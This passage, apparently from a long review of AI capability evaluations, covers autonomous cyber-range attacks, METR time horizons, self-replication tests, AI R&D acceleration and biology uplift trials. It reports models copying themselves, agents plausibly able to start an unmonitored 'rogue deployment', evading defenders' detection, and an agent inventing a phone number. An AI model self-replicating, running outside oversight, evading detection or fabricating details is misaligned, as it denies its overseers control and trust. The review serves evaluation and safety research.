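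Results also depend on how a tester divides the tokens. On tasks in which the model changes its surroundings as it works, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across separate attempts helped less than it did on question-and-answer tests. They measured this on tasks outside cybersecurity, but a model also changes a range as it works. In ten short attempts, the model begins at the start of the network each time, while in one long attempt it can build on the access it has already gained.

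### Average progress and full completion

Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten April attempts. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so Mythos Preview's failed attempts got only about two steps further than the older model's average. Most of the six-step gap between the two models' averages comes from the three complete runs.

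The average number of steps doesn't show how often a model completes the attack. An average of 22 could come from a model that usually stops ten steps short, but over ten runs it is compatible with any number of completions from zero to six. The completion rate, however, misses partial progress. It stayed at zero from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 while the average at a fixed budget rose more than fivefold, so completions alone would have shown no progress until a sudden jump in April.

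The averages are more useful until models can finish an attack, after which the completion rate is more useful. Only completion matters for an attack that achieves nothing until its last step. But in many real intrusions, an attacker may find something worth stealing halfway through, so a completion rate of zero does not rule out risk.

The runs also don't fit the arithmetic in the opening section, which assumed that every step was equally risky. According to the same blog post, the worst Opus 4.6 run at the higher limit completed 11 steps and the best completed 22. If every step had carried the same risk, some runs would probably have ended within the first few steps and others near the end. The clustering suggests that Opus 4.6 could complete the early steps easily but then reached a few that it could rarely or never get past. A modest improvement on those few steps could take a model from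 never finishing to finishing often, which may partly explain why completions rose so quickly in the spring.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which it meant to stay difficult for some time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design.

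AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The designers of The Last Ones knew that an attack could succeed because they had built in a route. Zero Energy's designers had considered how an attacker might proceed and had followed standard defensive practice, but they planted no route, so a model could have failed because none existed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can, without human help, discover an attack path in such a network and then use it.

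AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Those figures appear in many headlines, but its typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

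Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this range, but a model with a true success rate of about 75% would still get this result about 3% of the time. Both Astra models solved every run they finished, so their success rates don't show which is better. However, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of the time and about 40% of the money that the other Astra model did.

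GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The result therefore shows that Sol did much worse than its successors on the same test, but it does not rule out that Sol could complete the attack.

How the Astra models succeeded may matter as much as how often. AISI says they carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired tools when the ones they had were not enough. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. A model would probably need to work this way in a network with no planted route, where recognising a standard weakness may not be enough. In AISI's view, the results support OpenAI's rating of both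 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety policy.

### The limits of the Zero Energy result

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and it used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results therefore show what the model can do without safeguards, rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. OpenAI says that it released the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help, and that it vets people who want broader access. AISI's tests can't show whether those measures work.

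A misconfiguration also made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models too much access to internal systems at the start. They had no login credentials, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore much better evidence of how well the models move through a protected network than of whether they could have broken in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

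Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, and it has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this could make an attack easier or harder. There is less to search, but there are fewer ways in. In a real company, attackers can exploit staff mistakes and forgotten systems that are still connected. The models also had no internet access, so unlike most real attackers, they could not look anything up or download tools they lacked.

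AISI nevertheless says that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is well founded as a statement about the models' abilities against networks like Zero Energy, with the same starting access. Both Astra models reached the top of the scale the first time anyone used it, so the range cannot show how much further they could have gone, and better elicitation could only add to what AISI saw. But the results don't guarantee even one success against a larger network with people watching it, because the test contained no such network. AISI makes this distinction in its list of limits, but a reader who sees only the phrase can easily conclude that the models must perform at least as well in the real world.

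### Which objections remain

Critics had raised several objections to the results on The Last Ones, and AISI had raised most of them itself. The designers had deliberately built in a route for an attacker, and the network's security was weak. The model began inside the network, and it failed in most of its attempts. There were also no defenders to notice the attack or respond to it.

The objection about the planted route does not hold for Zero Energy, where the models found paths that AISI had not intentionally placed. The objection about reliability also fails, at least for this kind of network, because the two Astra models solved all 23 runs they finished.

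Zero Energy only partly answers the objection about weak security. Experts reviewed its design and automated controls were running, but "hardened" can mean different things. Irregular tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result if Zero Energy is better protected than The Last Ones but less well protected than the hardest targets in Irregular's tests. No common scale exists for comparing Zero Energy with those targets, and AISI says it cannot put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges.

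The objection about starting inside still stands because of the misconfiguration. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models from both starting positions, which provides some evidence on this point. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it began with a stolen employee credential. It was also the only model to succeed from outside with no credentials. Lack of starting access therefore stopped several models that could otherwise take control, but not the strongest one. This test does not show how the Astra models would do from outside Zero Energy.

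### The missing defenders

The most important open objection is that nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. Zero Energy had automated controls, but no security team was monitoring them and responding to what they showed. In the earlier ranges, models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI says that Zero Energy cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

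A mistake on an undefended range only makes the model use more tokens, whereas a mistake on a defended network may reveal the intrusion to defenders, who can then remove access that the model has spent hours gaining.

Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each hour of catching an intruder and ending the attack. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would then go undetected about 45% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's about 11% of the time. In this example the faster model would succeed about four times as often, even though the two look equally reliable on the undefended range.

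The 5% is invented, and the assumption behind it may be wrong. If detection depends on how many suspicious actions a model takes, taking the same actions in less time helps only if the model finishes before anyone can react to the alert. Finding out which assumption is closer to the truth would require tests on a range with defenders.

Some evidence suggests that models have improved less at staying hidden than at breaking in. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although the two models were at opposite ends of the scale on Zero Energy. If a defended network mainly tests evasion, the gap between them could be much smaller there than on Zero Energy. However, the evasion scores come from short exercises that test only one component of an attack.

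*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a paper from the vendor Alias Robotics, claims that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration, when the company's automated defender changed the network's defences during the attack. In several configurations, it reportedly stopped every attempt. The company is promoting its own approach, so these figures need independent confirmation.

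This variation is one reason defended ranges are hard to build and interpret. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments now probably need active defenders, because models have become too capable for simpler settings. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A 40% success rate against an experienced team would indicate much greater capability than the same rate against a single tired administrator. Testers would have to describe the defenders as carefully as the model, and ideally run human attackers against the same team for comparison.

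AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time response to incidents. In July, Armadin's David Slater told Axios that testers were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Zero Energy is a step toward such ranges and such measurements, but it does not include a human opponent.

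### The comparison with a human expert

After the April results, the blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* argued that an experienced person would be cheaper and more reliable than Mythos Preview, and at least as quick. (A pen tester, or penetration tester, is someone an organisation pays to attack its own systems.) The best Opus 4.6 run had cost $80. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and the post assumed it would also need more tokens for the later, harder steps, which led to an estimate of about $880 per run. With three successes in ten attempts, one success would take three or four runs and cost $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert working for 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to $2,625.

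The estimate of $880 looks too high. AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens per run, the same limit as in the Opus 4.6 run that cost $80. Five times that price is about $400, unless Mythos Preview used a more expensive mix of tokens. The post also relied on the March estimate of 14 human hours, although AISI's April report said 20. Changing either assumption makes the conclusion doubtful, as does the higher success rate AISI reported in May.

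| Calculation for The Last Ones | Model cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|
| As the post made it | $2,900–3,500 | $1,750–2,625 |
| With 20 human hours | $2,900–3,500 | $2,500–3,800 |
| With $400 per run | About $1,300 | $1,750–3,800 |
| With $880 per run and May's success rate | About $1,500 | $1,750–3,800 |

The post also favored the human expert by assuming that an expert would succeed on the first attempt every time. That is plausible for a skilled professional on a weakly defended network, but the post cites no trial in which people tried it. Its conclusion was a reasonable rough guess in April, and the author presented it as one, but the data available then did not settle the question.

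The December results make the argument very hard to defend for networks like these. At the post's hourly rates, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would pay an expert for between 53 and 81 minutes, so a person would have to solve Zero Energy in about that time to match the model on price. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, which it thinks would take a person at least 14 hours. Even if an expert needed only 14 hours for Zero Energy, an expert at the lowest rate would cost about ten times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra and four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

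The claim about reliability has not held up either. In April, the model failed in seven out of ten attempts, and those failures accounted for most of the estimated cost per success. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failures to add to its cost. Its average cost may be somewhat higher than its median if a few runs were very long, but this is unlikely to close a tenfold gap.

It is less clear how the models' speed compares with people's. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours are similar to AISI's estimate of how long a person would need for the easier range, and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours are much longer. But a model can run overnight, and anyone who can pay can run many copies at once. The fair comparison for the five-hour run would be with skilled people attacking Zero Energy from the same starting position. Some press coverage instead compared it with the five months AISI spent on the range, which, as Thesis9 points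 out, is how long the test took to build.

An attack also costs more than the price of a run, which covers only the use of the model. Somebody still has to choose a target, set up the system and do something with the result. The price also assumes access to a model without effective safeguards, which may be expensive or impossible to get. Defenders would raise the cost too, because the attacker would have to pay for failed attempts. If they stopped nine attempts in ten, and each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per success would rise to about $1,680. That is still slightly below the lowest estimate of what a human expert would cost on The Last Ones, and that estimate assumes that nobody stops the human.

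## Autonomy tests and measured research speed

An agent that solves a cyber range works for many hours without help, but only on one kind of job. Autonomy tests measure how far agents can get on their own in other long projects, mostly in software and AI research. One main worry is that an unsupervised agent could act against its developer's wishes, for example by copying itself to computers the developer doesn't control. The other is that agents that do AI research could speed up the development of more capable models, which would leave less time to make each one safe.

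The evidence ranges from benchmark tasks, to whole projects finished in open settings, to measurements of how fast a company's models are improving. Success on long benchmark tasks does not show that a company's research has sped up, because research includes work that benchmarks leave out.

### The time horizon

Like AISI's measure for cyber tasks, METR's *time horizon* is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times people who know the field but are new to the particular task. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as human time increases:

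*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The model's horizon is therefore four hours if the chosen success rate is 50%, but one hour if it is 80%.

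In 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and the post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has few tasks long enough to measure such horizons, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours.

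In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was 3.6 months, so the trend had not slowed.

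A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so a model's time horizon could double nearly four times in that range with little improvement in ability. Outside that range, difficulty rose about as METR had assumed, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a much bigger improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30. This casts more doubt on comparisons with early models than on the recent trend.

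The human times are another weak point. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that the tasks are contrived. If the people METR timed were slow, every horizon is too long, but the doubling time would not change if they were slow by the same factor on every task. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because models could be improving faster on them than on ordinary work.

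### When people judge the work

Automatic tests check whether code works, but the people who maintain a software project also care whether others can understand the code and build on it. In August 2025, METR reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use. In March 2026, METR reported a larger study in which project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes. The fixes came from models available up to late 2025, so the rejection rate may have fallen since.

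A time horizon depends heavily on this change in the definition of success. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, no task would be short enough for the model to reach a 50% acceptance rate, so it would have no 50% horizon. They probably reject less of the work on short tasks, but a horizon measured by automatic tests still can't be read directly as the length of job someone could hand to the model.

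METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, whereas it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

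Data from inside the companies also suggest that benchmark horizons are much longer than those for everyday research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. These figures imply a 50% horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

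Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so they are not direct measurements by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the internal horizons too short. Neither problem obviously explains a thirtyfold difference, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

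Another of Naam's ratios implies that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes. If that figure and the 46% describe similar agents, those agents fail a fifth of 12-minute tasks but complete nearly half of those lasting several hours. Length would then explain only part of their failures. The rest may come from unclear instructions or missing context, which can cause failure on short tasks as easily as on long ones.

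### Whole projects in open settings

Kapoor and colleagues, whose App Store experiment appeared in the opening section, define *open-world evaluations* as long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers assess by studying a few runs closely. They classify evaluations by five features:

- whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks
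- whether there are few enough tasks to inspect each one
- whether people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested
- whether researchers read the agent's logs or rely on a score

An evaluation can lack some of these features and still qualify. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into software a computer can run, at a cost of about $20,000. The agents worked in a closed environment, so this counted as end-to-end completion but not real-world completion. Publishing an app in the live App Store counted as both kinds of completion.

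In the App Store experiment, the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the supporting software, and the fifth was due to a problem with credentials that was the agent's fault. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store page showed a screenshot with formatting errors. Apple's approval was therefore good evidence that the agent could get through the process, but weak evidence that the app was good.

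The logs revealed behaviour that the outcome did not. While waiting for Apple, the agent cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour without being asked. It also invented the phone number described earlier, although it had asked for help with the credentials. The researchers had told the agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that this matters less when testing ability than when testing behaviour, because an agent that completes the task has shown that it can.

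Allowing people to help with incidental obstacles makes it easy to exaggerate the agent's independence. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every earlier example lacked at least one basic element, such as a record of the interventions, public logs, or a clear statement of what the test measured. Reactions to the compiler differed widely, partly because it lacked a clear statement of what was being measured. Admirers saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

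The tests are most useful as early warnings, because one success shows that a project is feasible, perhaps before agents can do it reliably or cheaply. A handful of runs isn't enough to rank models, since one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ. The examples also suggest that agents are consistently weaker at using graphical interfaces. Agents keep long coding projects on course when they have well-designed supporting software, but the tasks they can complete by looking at a screen and clicking are 10 to 100 times shorter than those they can complete in text.

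### Self-replication

Tests of self-replication measure whether an AI system can set up a running copy of itself. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, published in December 2024 by Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that a Meta model created a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials and an Alibaba model did so in 90%. Both models have downloadable weights. In March 2025, the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

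In these cases, the agents completed a fairly easy version of the task from start to finish. They already had access to the models' files, so they did not have to take them from a company protecting them. They also did not have to pay for computers or keep the copies running while someone tried to shut them down.

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, covers these missing parts but tests each one separately. Its 20 groups of tasks involve obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. AISI concluded that the models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many components and were improving quickly.

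AISI gave each model ten tries and counted a success if at least one try worked. If the tries were independent, a model would pass the 50% mark with a success rate of only about 7% per try. An agent that had to complete every stage in one attempt would do far worse than the headline score suggests.

The Fudan papers announced that models had crossed a red line, and RepliBench later found that they were not yet a threat. These findings are compatible because the tests differed. The Fudan group tested a complete task with the hardest obstacles removed, while AISI tested the obstacles separately. Neither showed an agent escaping and surviving outside its developer's control. Component scores rose quickly afterwards. In December 2025, AISI reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

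METR has since examined the related danger that agents working inside AI companies might start running without permission. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This judgement is based on the models' abilities, their behaviour and the companies' monitoring. It is more relevant to real conditions than a score on separate tasks, but it does not mean that an agent had started such a deployment.

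### Trials with software developers

Time horizons and open-world evaluations measure what agents do alone, while METR's trials with developers measure uplift, or how much AI changes people's speed. In the first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools. The result is sound for the tools of early 2025 but is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

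METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial covered more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
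| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the second trial are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because developers who relied most on AI were reluctant to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Leaving out such tasks excludes the cases in which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

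Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI for a whole period would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but even fewer heavy AI users would then agree to take part.

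A survey that METR published in May 2026 distinguished between the "speed" gained from AI and the "value" that developers or their teams would see in the results. If agents make it easy to do minor jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, speed rises more than value. AI can also make more valuable work possible, which a measure of speed may not capture.

Counting code has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. A simple calculation supports that caution. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project still needs the same amount of code. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could complete only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. For their output of code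 to rise eightfold, coding must have taken up at least seven-eighths of their time, or they must now be writing more code per project. METR's Thomas Kwa has tried to infer research speed from Anthropic's figure, but others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

### How fast the companies are advancing

One way to avoid these problems is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

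METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates from different analyses.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
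|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Estimates across analyses go as low as almost no acceleration, which is why METR said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

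Unlike the developer trials, this assessment had no group working without AI. It compared Anthropic with its own past, so METR had to judge separately how much of the change was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that share is right and the overall rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

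nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. The two explanations predict different futures. A late gain from reasoning training would leave Anthropic on a faster but steady path, while a gain from AI assistance should grow as the models improve. One year of data is too little to decide between them.

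Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, so they can't fully judge whether the evidence supports its view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers have good reason to believe it reached its view honestly.

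Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) explains that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

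This is consistent with METR's finding, because the two companies may be advancing at different rates and each used its own index. It shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a measurable change in the pace of research. Anthropic has also said that AI writes most of its code, but that alone is not evidence that its research has doubled in speed.

A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark about the causes of progress and the October finding about its rate could both be right if AI contributes a great deal but research is also becoming harder, so that the company needs the help to maintain its old pace. The pace may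 also have changed after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more optimistic than the data justified.

OpenAI's position lies between these. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those measures. It also announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, reported two months later, shows that being able to do some long tasks does not mean being able to do most shorter ones.

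### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a capability threshold for AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Because expected progress counts, the company can meet the threshold before anyone has measured a doubling.

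In a review published in May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators, which is too close to the threshold of two to tell whether the company had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated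 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

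The declaration therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate. That estimate also doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met the observed version of the threshold, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR used the company's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research by the end of that period, the pace without AI was slower and the true ratio is higher than METR's. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch of faster progress, the policy's baseline is faster than METR's and the ratio is lower.

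## Trials of people with and without a model

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress had no such comparison group. Because of this comparison, the trials give more direct evidence than any model's score about whether AI will enable people to do harm they could not otherwise do.

### Why random assignment matters

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour security contest in which about 73% of AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. But the teams chose which category to enter. Someone who can connect an AI agent to a contest platform may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, so the results don't show how much of the gap was due to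 the AI.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the model. Skill and motivation then balance out between the groups on average, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck alone would be likely to produce. They still have to choose what to compare the model with. Most trials use ordinary internet access, but researchers have to block the AI-written summaries that search engines now show to keep AI away from the control group.

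Paskov and colleagues describe further problems that a drug trial rarely has. The model may change during the trial, and so may participants' skill in using it. Participants also know whether they have the model, which can affect how hard they try. Fifteen of the 16 studies their interviewees discussed were randomised. Three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the public record is incomplete.

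In early 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a study in which people worked, with or without a model, on written plans for a biological attack. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between the two groups. Both scored written work instead of laboratory results, and the models they used are now several generations old.

### Biology tasks on a computer

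*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported much larger effects in a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from the first half of 2025.

After adjustment, accuracy was just over 17% for novices with models and about 5% for the controls. This is a large effect, with accuracy roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio and the 4.16 appears to be one too. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

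On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The 5.1% is close to chance, so the internet alone seems to have helped very little. Novices with models beat the experts' average of 22.2% on this test, and beat experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so limited time may explain part of the gap.

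The design was weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without models, usually on a single coding task. The other six task sets, including the virology questions, went to ten people without technical backgrounds, who alternated between the two conditions. This allowed the researchers to compare each person's results with and without a model, but ten people can't represent novices in general. Even so, a fivefold difference on the virology test is too large for this weakness alone to explain.

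One task set, a long virology exercise, showed no uplift. The control group averaged 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%. Measured uplift depends heavily on what the control group is given, and here both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, which may have provided much of the help a model otherwise would have. The result is also harder to interpret because the exercise was missing an instruction and the models refused some requests.

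Models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many novices must have rejected good answers, asked poor questions or failed to choose between models that disagreed. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, so the result is weak evidence that people improve on what a model can do alone.

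The novices were also poor judges of whether their answers were right. When those with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer that only loses a mark on a test can waste days of work in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This suggests that safeguards rarely hindered them, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards should have applied to these questions.

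### Novices in a laboratory

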